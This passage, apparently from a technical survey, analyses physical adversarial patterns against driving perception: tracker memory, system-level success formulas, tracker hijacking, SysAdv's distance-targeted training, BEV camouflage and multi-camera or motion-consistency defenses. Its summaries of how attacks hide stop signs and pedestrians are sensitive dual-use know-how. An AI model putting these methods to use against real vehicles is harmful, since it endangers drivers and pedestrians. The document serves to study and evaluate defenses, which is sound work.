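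Protection against a new pattern is weaker. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) computed a patch against YOLO v10, retrained the detector on it, and repeated both steps on the retrained detector for several rounds. They tested each detector on fresh patches made in the same way as the training patches. Retraining lowered AP without patches only from 0.59 to 0.58 on a strict version of the score. Plain gray patches lowered the original detector's AP to 0.52.

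When Bayer and colleagues trained each detector on only the latest patch, every retrained detector resisted first-round patches better than the original did. But averaged over all rounds, computed patches still lowered AP by 0.10 more than gray ones. Training on three new patches per round helped against the newest patches, but detectors then did worse against those from the round before. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data fixed this, though patches from later rounds still lowered AP noticeably.

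Filters depend on variety in the same way. Zheng and colleagues retrained three filters on different collections of patches, then tested them on two patterns absent from all the collections, Wu and colleagues' sweatshirt and Xu and colleagues' T-shirt. The figures are AP for detecting people.

| Filter | Test pattern | Original filter | Retrained on Apricot | Retrained on GAP | Retrained on Zheng and colleagues' set |
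|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Sweatshirt | 4.2% | – | 63.2% | 71.3% |
| SAC | T-shirt | 34.3% | – | 45.1% | 64.5% |
| Ad-YOLO | Sweatshirt | 18.3% | 14.4% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| Ad-YOLO | T-shirt | 8.2% | 17.3% | 29.8% | 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | Sweatshirt | 52.2% | 43.9% | – | 73.2% |
| NAPGuard | T-shirt | 50.2% | 41.3% | – | 70.9% |

Apricot has 60 kinds of patch but only 1,011 images, and training on it made NAPGuard worse. NAPGuard's original training set, GAP, has 25 kinds in 9,266 images. The largest collection gave the best result every time, though Ad-YOLO remained poor. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) likewise reports that most of the earlier convolutional networks trained to spot patches did poorly on unfamiliar ones. A new design can also evade a filter almost entirely. In tests on 525 real photographs per pattern, NAPGuard flagged T-SEA patches in 378 photographs and the *AdvSerial*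 clothing, which has no sharp seams between its tiles, in one.

The attacker also has some advantages in speed. Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one graphics card to compute a patch, while PBCAT's training took 44 hours on eight. The attacker's slow step is applying the new pattern, which takes longer for a fleet of painted vehicles than for one person with a printed shirt. The defender also has to discover that there is a pattern to photograph, which may take time because a successful hiding attack sets off no alarm.

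After a detector is retrained, the attacker needs the new version or a good substitute to recover. The attacker can also harden a surrogate. When Bayer and colleagues did this and kept all earlier patches in the training, patches from later rounds tended to work better against 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. The approach is less promising against hardened targets, since AP stayed between 60% and 83% when Li and colleagues computed patches on one PBCAT-trained detector and tested them on another.

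## Repeated frames: tracking, memory and the odds of staying hidden

Retraining makes a detector harder to fool in any single image. But a camera on a car records the same object many times, and even a weak detector may need to find it in only a few frames. Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss a stop sign in half of all frames. If the misses are independent, the sign stays hidden through five frames with a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. With the same per-frame success rate, the pattern could instead work in every frame of half the car's approaches and in no frame of the other half. The probability that the sign stays hidden would then be 50%, however many frames there are.

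Most real approaches probably fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the miss rate in one approach, which varies with the light, the road and the camera. If the looks within an approach are independent, the average chance of staying hidden through *n* of them is

E[*q*ⁿ] ≥ (E[*q*])ⁿ,

so variation between approaches helps an attacker who needs every look to fail. For example, if *q* is 90% in half of the approaches and 10% in the rest, the chance of surviving five looks is 29.5%. There is also an upper limit that holds however the looks are related. The sign cannot stay hidden through a whole approach more often than it stays hidden in the look where the pattern works worst.

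Consecutive frames are highly correlated. At 25 mph and 20 frames per second, a car moves 56 centimeters between frames, which changes the apparent size of a sign 20 meters ahead by about 3%. The print, the light and the camera stay the same. A pattern that works in one frame will therefore usually work in the next, so a frame from a clearly different angle helps the defender more than another from the same angle.

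### When one sighting is enough

How many times a pattern must fool the detector depends on what the car's software does with each detection. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars and found that some have spatial memory, so one correct detection anywhere on the approach defeats a hiding attack. They express this effect as a formula.

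Let *d* be the distance from which the detector normally finds a clean sign, *v* the car's speed, and *t* the time the software needs to memorize a sign it is detecting. The car covers *vt* meters in that time, so the approach contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) stretches in which the software could memorize the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is the product of the *m* success rates.

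Testers usually measure success over fixed distances, such as every 5 meters, instead of over stretches of length *vt*. With *n* measured segments, each one stands for *m*/*n* stretches, so its success rate *f*ᵢ enters the product *m*/*n* times. This gives the system-level success rate for hiding attacks:

SysHA = Π *f*ᵢ^(*d*/(*nvt*)), multiplied over all *n* segments.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. Its system-level success rate is therefore

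SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d*/(*nvt*)).

With a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%. At equal success rates per stretch, hiding a sign is never easier than making one appear, because hiding requires success in every stretch and appearing requires it in only one. This holds as long as the approach is long enough for the software to memorize a sign at all.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to three hiding attacks that they rebuilt: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (RP2), the attack of Zhao and colleagues, and FTE, from 2022. Each was tested outdoors on the detector it was computed for. The table gives the per-frame success rate by distance.

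| Distance | RP2 on YOLO v2 | Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3 | FTE on YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

For RP2, the product of the six rates is 0.0065. At 25 mph the car covers 11.2 meters per second, so if the software needs one second of detection, the exponent is 5/11.2, or about 0.45, and SysHA is 10.5%. If half a second is enough, the exponent doubles and SysHA falls to 1.1%. A faster car gives the software fewer opportunities, and at 35 mph SysHA for the one-second case rises to 20%. The 6.6% in the table averages three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and 20 memory times from 0.05 to 1 second, so it depends heavily on which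 memory times the team included.

The assumption of independence matters less here than one might expect. If the car remembers the sign after detecting it in a single frame, RP2 can hide it in at most 10.0% of approaches, however much the misses cluster, because that is its success rate between 5 and 10 meters. The limit for FTE is 3.1%. Zhao and colleagues' attack does much better because its success rate does not fall as low in any distance range.

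The formula also treats the attack's per-frame success rate in a stretch as the chance that the software fails to memorize the sign there, but these can be very different. Over ten independent frames with a 50% success rate, software that needs one detection would almost certainly memorize the sign and software that needs ten in a row almost certainly would not, yet the formula gives 50% for both. Another weakness is that it gives a sighting at 3 meters the same weight as one at 25 meters. That makes sense for a dashboard display, but a car that first detects a stop sign at 3 meters will not stop in time.

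Variation again helped the attacker when Wang and colleagues tested the patterns on six other detectors. RP2's average per-frame rate fell to 42.6%, but its average SysHA rose to 14.5%, more than double its SysHA on the detector it was computed for. Probably one or two of the six detectors missed the sign at nearly every distance, which would raise the average SysHA even if the others found the sign easily.

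Memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Zhao and colleagues' hiding and appearing attacks each had full access to the target detector, the hiding attack had about three times the per-frame success rate, but its SysHA was 45.1%, while the appearing attack's SysAA was 87.6%. On the six other detectors, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%. Because of memory, an attacker also gains little from refining a fake sign. Zhao and colleagues proposed nesting a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. Adding this to RP2's appearing attack raised its per-frame success rate from below 70% to above 80%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

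### How a tracker remembers and forgets

Trackers have a shorter memory, measured in frames instead of distance. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design, in which the tracker stores a position and a velocity for each known object, together called its track. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, predicts where each object should be in the next frame. The tracker then pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes so that they overlap as much as possible. Each matched detection corrects the position and velocity of its track.

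Two thresholds protect this process from the detector's mistakes. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes the track only after R frames without a match. Earlier research recommended setting H to the number of frames in 0.2 seconds and R to the number in 2 seconds, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

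A hiding attack on an object that the car is already tracking would then need 60 misses in a row. Jia and colleagues express this as a per-frame success rate of more than 98%, since one detection in 60 frames would preserve the track. If misses were independent, a success rate of 59 in 60 would give only a 36% chance of 60 consecutive misses, and raising that chance to 95% would require a rate of about 99.9%. If misses cluster, a much lower average rate could be enough.

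Some driving software drops a missed object much sooner. Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses an H of 4 and an R of 6, and Autoware.AI, another open-source system, uses an H of 3 and an R of 5. Causing six consecutive misses is much easier than causing 60, so whether an attack works depends partly on R, which most attack papers never mention.

### Simulated drives toward a stop sign

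In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding attacks make a car run a stop sign. Their group at the University of California, Irvine, later derived SysHA. They printed stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, stood them beside a road and filmed them from 45 meters down to 4 meters. They divided this distance into nine ranges and ran the detector on at least 400 frames from each to measure how often it found the sign.

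They then ran a simulated car with a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and standard steering and braking controllers. The simulator supplied perfect detections of the stop sign, and the program dropped each one at random at the miss rate measured for that distance. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At speeds where it reliably stopped for a clean sign, none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation.

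The study's main contrast is between zero violations and per-frame success rates of up to 71.2%. But those rates, like the ones from the early stop-sign tests, include misses that the pattern did not cause. The paper also gives detection rates for clean signs, and averaging them over the same nine ranges changes how effective the attacks appear.

| Attack and detector | Misses with the pattern | Misses with a clean sign | Violations |
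|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign from more than 20 meters away, so RP2's score of almost 100% at that range doesn't show that the pattern worked. Between 5 and 20 meters, the distances that mattered most for this detector, YOLO v2 missed the patterned sign in 33.1% of frames and the clean one in 32.5%. The pattern had almost no effect where the car needed to see the sign, so the lack of violations is weaker evidence of the protection a tracker provides than the headline result suggests.

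The RP2 rates in the SysHA table are the same measurements, so YOLO v2's short range inflates their 56.8% average too. The short range does not affect SysHA, because a segment with a 100% success rate multiplies the product by 1.

### Aiming at the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two choices attackers make when computing a pattern. One is how often to show the detector each size of sign. Earlier attacks drew sizes uniformly from a range, but a car approaching at a steady speed records many more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one.

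By the pinhole relation, a sign of width L at distance D appears *s* = *f*L/D pixels wide, with *f* now the focal length. If the car starts at distance D₀ and records η frames per second at speed *v*, then by the time the sign has grown to size *s* the camera has recorded

F = (D₀ − *f*L/*s*) · η/*v*

frames. The number of frames per pixel of size is the derivative,

dF/d*s* = η*f*L/(*v* *s*²),

which falls with the square of the size. Of the frames in which a sign is between 30 and 416 pixels wide, about 75% show it at less than 100 pixels. Uniform sampling would give those sizes only 18% of the training.

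The other choice is the range of distances. Once a car is too close to stop, detecting the sign no longer helps, so hiding it at that range doesn't help the attacker. Wang and colleagues' fix, SysAdv, samples each sign size *s* with probability proportional to 1/*s*², using only sizes that occur between the braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector finds a clean sign. In simulation, an RP2 pattern computed for sizes of 30 to 100 pixels succeeded in 81% of frames at 15 to 20 meters, compared with 1% for one computed for sizes up to 416 pixels. The next table gives the violation rates in the simulated drives, each based on ten runs.

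| Attack | Speed | Original | 1/*s*² sampling only | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

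With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to around 70%, although the overall per-frame success rate rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. The gains came at the distances that matter for causing a violation. For FTE on YOLO v5, success between 20 and 25 meters rose from 11.8% to 93.4%. The attack remained weak at 25 mph, where the car can brake later and the pattern therefore also has to work at 10 to 15 meters. Even the 10% in the table required an additional smoothness penalty.

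Violations also occurred with the original FTE pattern when braking was gentler. The main tests used braking distances of about 15 meters at 30 mph and 20 meters at 35 mph, which correspond to hard braking at 6 meters per second squared. Wang and colleagues also tested braking at 3.4 meters per second squared from 35 mph, which takes about 36 meters. The original pattern then led to violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. YOLO v5 found even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames at that distance, so some of those violations might have happened without the pattern. The paper gives no violation rate for a clean sign under gentle braking.

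Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. With Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The original pattern's collision rate depended strongly on speed. At 25 mph it was 20% with YOLO v2 and zero with YOLO v3 and v5, while at 35 mph it ranged from 60% to 100%. A faster car has to detect the person from farther away, where the detectors missed the patterned person more often. But the team measured the miss rates on videos with the pattern added digitally, so the rates don't reflect the losses from printing it. They also did not report a collision rate for a person in plain clothes.

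All of these attacks date from 2018 to 2022, and the attacker had full access to the detector. The study shows that whether an attack affects the car can depend on the training distances chosen. It does not give a failure rate for current cars.

### Misses that come in runs

The simulation also simplified matters by deciding separately for each frame whether to drop the detection, which made misses within each range of distances independent. At a miss rate of 60%, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, and for 40 frames it is about one in a billion. In real video, neighboring frames are so alike that misses cluster.

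A simple model shows how much this can matter. It keeps the overall miss rate at 60% but makes a miss more likely when the detector missed the sign in the previous frame. The last two columns give the share of a very long drive during which a tracker that needs four consecutive detections to create a track would have lost the sign.

| Chance of a miss after a miss | Six misses in a row | 40 misses in a row | Untracked, R = 6 | Untracked, R = 40 |
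|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (independent) | 4.7% | almost 0 | 55% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 1% | 53% | 2% |
| 98% | 54% | 27% | 58% | 30% |

With Apollo's short memory, the sign would be untracked for more than half of the time whether or not the misses cluster. Six misses in a row are unlikely at any given moment, but they eventually happen, and the tracker then needs four detections in a row to recover. With a memory of 40 frames, the attack would hide the sign for almost a third of the time if the misses were strongly clustered, but would have almost no chance of hiding it if they were independent.

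The simulations may therefore have understated the danger for cars with long-memory trackers. The size of any understatement depends on how real misses cluster, which can't be worked out from the published rates because they are averages over 400 frames. The group's later tests on commercial cars provide some evidence of strong dependence between frames, since each combination of pattern, sign and car gave the same result in all three drives. To settle the question, researchers would need to publish the sequence of hits and misses from each approach, or feed whole recorded sequences into the tracker instead of random draws.

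### Turning the tracker against the car

An attacker can also use a tracker's memory instead of trying to outlast it, a method Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking. The pattern has to erase the real box around a car and create a similar one slightly to the side. The false box must overlap the predicted position enough for the tracker to match it to the same car, but otherwise lie as far away as possible. The tracker then estimates that the car is moving sideways.

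If the filter applies half of any discrepancy to the position and a fifth to the speed, a box shifted by 40 pixels moves the track by 20 pixels and gives it a sideways speed of 8 pixels per frame. If the attack stops there, the next prediction is 28 pixels from the real car. When the boxes are 100 pixels wide, the predicted and real ones still overlap enough that the tracker may match them again and recover. After two or three attacked frames, the track has usually moved too far for the tracker to match it to the car. The track drifts without a matching detection until R frames have passed, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it in H frames.

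Jia and colleagues tested tracker hijacking on 20 clips of real traffic with YOLO v3. It took two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three. An ordinary hiding attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted R frames, the number of frames the tracker keeps an object's track after detections stop.

The consequences depend on the direction of the false movement. If the pattern moves a parked car's track into the road, the driving software registers a vehicle cutting in for up to two seconds and may brake hard. If it moves the track of the car in front out of the lane, that car is missing for only 0.2 seconds with the recommended settings. At 30 mph the following car travels less than 3 meters in that time, which would rarely cause a crash. Spatial memory also prolongs false objects and restores missing ones.

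Jia and colleagues ran all these tests on digital video and computed changes frame by frame. A printed pattern cannot switch from creating a false box to erasing the real one, and it does not disappear after three frames. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes a physical version from 2022 in which Muller and colleagues avoided this limitation by projecting patterns into the scene. They attacked Siamese trackers, which follow a single object by comparing each new image with a stored picture of it. *ControlLoc* (2024) also demonstrates hijacking in the physical world.

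Later attacks exploit other parts of the tracker's memory. *FlyTrap* (2025) targets cameras that follow one person, such as those on drones, with a pattern printed on an umbrella. The pattern makes the tracker's box shrink to a small part of the umbrella. The size of each box sets the area the tracker searches in the next frame, so the error carries over. In one test, a second person walked close by without breaking the effect. A drone that judges distance by the size of the box would fly closer as the box shrinks.

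Some attacks need no pattern. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), an object moves along a path that makes the tracker swap its identity with another object's. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound to disturb the motorized mount that keeps a camera steady. This shifts the image, so the target's predicted position falls closer to another object and the tracker follows that object instead.

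Newer trackers often replace the Kalman filter with a neural network that carries a learned description of each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks this stored description. On videos with about 150 objects per frame, it lowered the HOTA score of one such tracker, Samba, from 62.5 to 46.9. HOTA combines how well a tracker finds objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. Two older attacks, designed to disrupt detections, lowered Samba's score only to about 60. Against another tracker, MOTR, the older attacks did about as well as the new ones, so the advantage depends on the tracker's design.

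Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, took the opposite approach and flooded the tracker with false boxes. They made faint digital changes to whole images from a driving simulator and tested four trackers that use Kalman filters. With YOLO v3 as the detector, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. Another score, which subtracts all errors from a perfect 100%, fell as low as −773%, or almost nine errors for every real object. Wu and colleagues conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise tracking.

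That conclusion does not apply to hiding attacks, because a tracker cannot filter out large numbers of persistent false boxes but is designed to bridge the gaps left by missed detections. The false boxes may also do less harm to a car than the scores suggest. When Wu and colleagues applied the same change to every frame, which is closer to what a physical attack could do, most of the false boxes were labelled as birds or chairs, which driving software often ignores.

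### Does it move like what it looks like?

A sequence of frames also lets a defender check whether an object moves the way its label implies. A printed pattern can make a detector label a car as a person, but it doesn't change how the car moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, a defense based on this check. A small neural network receives only the position, height and width of an object's box in each frame and predicts the object's class. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames are enough for a reliable prediction.

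PercepGuard was tested on real traffic videos with patches that made YOLO v3 label cars as people. It caught more than 99% of these attacks when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can compute a patch that also changes the bounding box from wide to tall, like a person's. PercepGuard caught 85.7% of these attacks when they used the largest patches, which could cover the back of most cars.

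Man and colleagues then gave the network two more inputs, the speed of the camera's own car and the relative speed of the object. A tall box that keeps pace with a car at highway speed is unlikely to be a pedestrian. In simulation, the added inputs raised the detection rate to 99%. The rate fell to 85% when the attacker could also falsify the car's speed sensor, an attack that would require equipment within centimeters of the car. In trials with real patches displayed on a screen or projected, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

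False alarms are the main practical obstacle. PercepGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary objects in the real videos. If errors were independent, a car tracking 20 objects would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It could not brake for every alarm, so it would need a milder response, such as checking another sensor.

Later defenses use other kinds of evidence. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks a tracked object by estimating its component parts. The paper reports that an attacker who knows about the defense needs changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning about an object to detect a wrong label.

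These defenses look for objects with the wrong label, and a hiding attack may leave no object to check. But Zhang and colleagues point out that many attacks succeed unevenly from frame to frame, which gives consistency checks something to detect. A track that repeatedly ends in the middle of an empty road, with nothing blocking the view, would be suspicious. PercepGuard doesn't test for this, and no such test could catch a pattern that hid the object in every frame.

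## Several cameras, or one that moves

A view from a clearly different angle helps a detector more than another view from the same place, and there are three ways to get one. A driverless car carries a ring of cameras, though they mostly point in different directions. Surveillance cameras around a square, or vehicles that share their images, can capture one object from several sides at once. A drone or robot may have only one camera but can move it to get a better view.

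### The ring of cameras on a car

Six cameras around a car that each see 70 degrees cover 420 degrees in total, so only 60 of the 360 degrees around the car fall within two cameras' view. Elsewhere, an object appears in one image, and no other camera can correct a miss. Even in the overlap, the second image adds little, because two cameras a meter apart see an object 10 meters away from angles that differ by only about 6 degrees.

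Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, tested a harder case for the attacker. They placed three webcams in a row, 70 centimeters apart, and ran a separate copy of YOLO v3 on each. They showed appearing attacks, which are images designed to be detected as a person, car, traffic light or stop sign, on a screen 1 to 2 meters away. The outer cameras viewed the screen from 19 to 35 degrees off center. They would view a road sign 20 meters ahead from only 2 degrees off center with the same spacing.

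The team compared patches made with ShapeShifter's method to patches made with their own method, Transcender-MC, which renders the patch on a 3D object from three camera positions in every round. Transcender-MC fooled at least one camera in 71% of trials and ShapeShifter in 51%. The improvement came mostly from traffic lights and stop signs. The average score for stop signs rose from 0.42 to 2.54 on a scale from 0 to 9 that combines the number of cameras fooled with their confidence. The average stayed at about 3.6 for cars and rose only from 4.3 to 4.4 for people.

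How much the extra cameras help depends on how the car combines their results. If it reacts to an object that any camera reports, an appearing attack has to fool only one camera, while a hiding attack has to fool every camera that sees the object. If the cameras must agree before the car reacts, a hiding attack has to fool only one of them, while an appearing attack has to fool them all.

### How a bird's-eye-view model merges images

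Many driving systems use a bird's-eye-view (BEV) model instead of a separate detector for each camera. The model first turns each image into numerical features. It then has to estimate where on the ground each feature belongs, because a flat image does not directly show this.

The models BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate how likely each point in the image is to lie at each distance, then spread the point's features along the line of sight in those proportions. If a point has a 70% chance of being 12 meters away and a 30% chance of being 14 meters away, the map cell at 12 meters gets 70% of the features' strength and the cell at 14 meters gets 30%. BEVFormer starts from the map instead. For each cell, it calculates where that spot would appear in each camera's image and collects the features found there. It also uses its map from earlier frames. In all three models, a final network finds the objects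 in the map and draws a 3D box around each.

A pattern could interfere at any of these steps. It could weaken the features of a car, distort the car's estimated distance so that the features land in the wrong cells, or make empty cells look occupied. A second camera can counteract this only if it contributes to the same cells, and it usually sees the same pattern.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison of BEV models with other 3D detectors in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*. They used nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded from a car with six cameras, and added patches digitally so that each kept its place on the object in every view. In one test they patched only objects visible to two cameras and recomputed the patches for every frame. In the other they patched all objects and kept each patch the same throughout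 a sequence. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which combines AP with errors in properties such as position and size. The patches were about 5% of the object's size in the image.

| Model | Uses a BEV map | Objects in two views: no patch | New patch each frame | All objects: no patch | Fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 32.5 | 22.2 | 37.7 | 20.6 |
| DETR3D | No | 39.1 | 15.2 | 42.2 | 28.3 |
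| BEVDet | Yes | 33.8 | 11.1 | 37.2 | 12.7 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 37.7 | 11.8 | 40.4 | 17.7 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 45.0 | 14.8 | 47.9 | 35.0 |

Zhu and colleagues concluded that BEV models are more vulnerable to attack, although they cope better with blur, digital distortions and missing cameras. In the two-view test, however, the larger gap was between the models that combine views and the one that does not. The four that combine views lost 61% to 69% of their scores, while FCOS3D, which treats each image separately, lost 32%. DETR3D combines views without a BEV map and did almost as badly as the BEV models. Unlike a missing camera, an attacked camera adds misleading information, which can spread when views are merged.

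To find out why BEV models are vulnerable, the team added faint noise to whole images and compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, which extracts image features with the same type of network. The noise changed those features by similar amounts, so the difference in vulnerability had to arise later. In BEVFormer's map, the noise produced strong signals in empty areas and many false objects. A low detection score does not necessarily mean that the model missed a real car, because false objects also lower the score.

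Only the fixed patch could exist on a real object, and BEVFormer did best against it, losing 27% of its score. Zhu and colleagues credit BEVFormer's use of earlier frames. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) also found that BEV models were more robust when they used more information from past frames. However, they tested ordinary image problems, not attacks.

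### Camouflage computed on the map

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues presented BEVCA, a camouflage for whole cars, in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*. BEVCA is designed to make the bird's-eye-view (BEV) map look as if the car were not there, rather than to lower a detection score.

The team rendered 2,500 scenes in the CARLA simulator as six cameras on another vehicle would see them, then rendered the same scenes without the target car. The program feeds both versions to BEVFormer-base and minimizes

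L = average of |B(with car) − B(without car)|, over the map cells near the car,

where B is the set of features in the BEV map. A smoothness penalty is added to this loss. "Near" means within 15 meters of the car's distance from the cameras and 15 degrees of its direction. This mask is essential because the car affects only about 3% of the map. When the program compared the whole map, changes elsewhere swamped the car's signal and the camouflage had almost no effect.

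The next table compares BEVCA with a patch made for 3D detectors and with camouflage made for single-image detectors, including FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA from earlier. CNCA is a 2024 method from the same group. Lift-Splat-Shoot marks which parts of the map contain vehicles, and its score is the overlap between the marked area and the true one. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Finish | AP, BEVFormer-base | AP, BEVFormer-small | Overlap, Lift-Splat-Shoot |
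|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.618 | 0.721 | 0.509 |
| Patch | 0.601 | 0.702 | 0.479 |
| FCA | 0.593 | 0.696 | 0.442 |
| DTA | 0.578 | 0.663 | 0.372 |
| CNCA | 0.567 | 0.626 | 0.306 |
| RAUCA | 0.562 | 0.682 | 0.380 |
| ACTIVE | 0.559 | 0.664 | 0.367 |
| BEVCA | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.253 |

The comparison favors BEVCA because Lyu and colleagues used the older patterns as published and did not recompute them for BEV models. In a fairer test, they kept their own renderer and target model but designed the camouflage to lower detection scores. AP fell only to 0.564, about the same as with the older camouflage. Attacking the image features before the model merges them lowered AP to 0.392. Much of the gain therefore comes from attacking features, and the masked map adds the rest.

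BEVCA also transfers better to detectors similar to the one it was designed to attack. Lift-Splat-Shoot, which builds its map differently, was the only detector in the simulated tests that wasn't a version of BEVFormer. BEVCA's lead over CNCA against it was only 0.053.

BEVCA's effect also varied with the car's position. Lyu and colleagues tested 24 combinations of distance and direction, with 40 scenes for each. For a car at 180 degrees, AP was 0.123 at 10 meters, 0.641 at 15 meters, 0.404 at 25 meters and 0.001 at 40 meters. A car moving through those distances would be as easy to detect as a normally painted car at 15 meters and nearly undetectable at 40 meters.

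### BEVCA on a real car

For the physical test, the team covered a full-size Audi with printed camouflage and recorded it with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They collected 150 samples each for normal paint, CNCA and BEVCA, from various distances and directions. They counted an attack as successful when a model detected the car with normal paint but not with camouflage.

BEVCA succeeded 49.60% of the time against BEVFormer-base, the model it was computed on. Against three black-box models, it averaged 51.18%, compared with 35.76% for CNCA. The three models were BEVFormer-small (46.99%) and two versions of BEVDet (64.41% and 42.13%). BEVDet builds its map differently from BEVFormer, so these results are better evidence of transfer than the simulated detection results.

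The success criterion favors the attacker. A detection counted only if the predicted box and the true one had an intersection over union of at least 0.5. For a car 4.8 meters long, a box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted lengthwise by more than 1.6 meters, but a following vehicle could still brake for a car that it places 2 meters from its true position. Lyu and colleagues report both missing cars and badly placed boxes in their simulated examples.

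The test also counted each sample separately, so it doesn't show whether the misses were consecutive, which they would have to be for the car to stay hidden.

Retraining worked well for some models. After training on 500 simulated samples with the camouflage, BEVFormer-base detected the camouflaged car with an AP of 0.615, almost the same as for normal paint. BEVFormer-small recovered only to 0.479, well below its original 0.721. The training and test used the same camouflage, so these figures do not measure how well the retrained models would detect a car with a different one.

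Simpler defenses did little. Heavy blurring of the camera images raised AP from 0.191 to 0.283, while strong JPEG compression lowered it to 0.113, although the paper lists compression among the measures that can weaken the attack.

### Cameras on different sides

Cameras at separate locations give the defender views that differ much more. If a system reports a person whenever any camera detects one, the attacker has to keep the highest score among all *K* cameras low. The objective becomes to find the pattern *p* that minimizes

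E[ max sₖ(*p*) ], over cameras k = 1 to *K*,

where sₖ is the person's score in camera k. Unlike in ordinary EOT, a good result from the front cannot make up for a bad one from the side.

In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, the 2021 study of patches projected into other cameras' views, Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues measured how much a patch's effect varies between views. They added patches to the front and back of each person in Wildtrack, a set of pedestrian videos from seven cameras. In one group of cameras, the patch cut the share of people that YOLO v2 found from 43.4% to 9.7% in the reference view and from 24.6% to 10.3% in a second view, but only from 23.0% to 20.9% in a third. The paper reports a loss of up to half the patch's effect on Wildtrack, but in that third view the patch lost nearly all its effect. YOLO v2 also missed most people even without the patch, so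 Wildtrack is a poor test of how well several cameras protect against a patch.

The team's own photographs give clearer evidence, because YOLO v2 found every unpatched person in them. The team photographed 18 people from seven angles. It computed one patch for only the front view (90 degrees) and the other for both the front view and the 60-degree view.

| Camera angle | People found, first patch | People found, second patch |
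|---|---|---|
| 5° | 70.6% | 64.7% |
| 30° | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| 60° | 91.7% | 100% |
| 90° (front) | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| 120° | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| 150° | 92.9% | 82.1% |
| 175° | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The first patch hid people from the front camera 61% of the time, but it could hide them from all seven cameras at most about 7% of the time, because it succeeded only that often at 120 and 150 degrees. Adding the 60-degree view to the training made the second patch better from the front but useless at 60 degrees. Each angle had at most 36 photographs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the front and the neighboring views is large.

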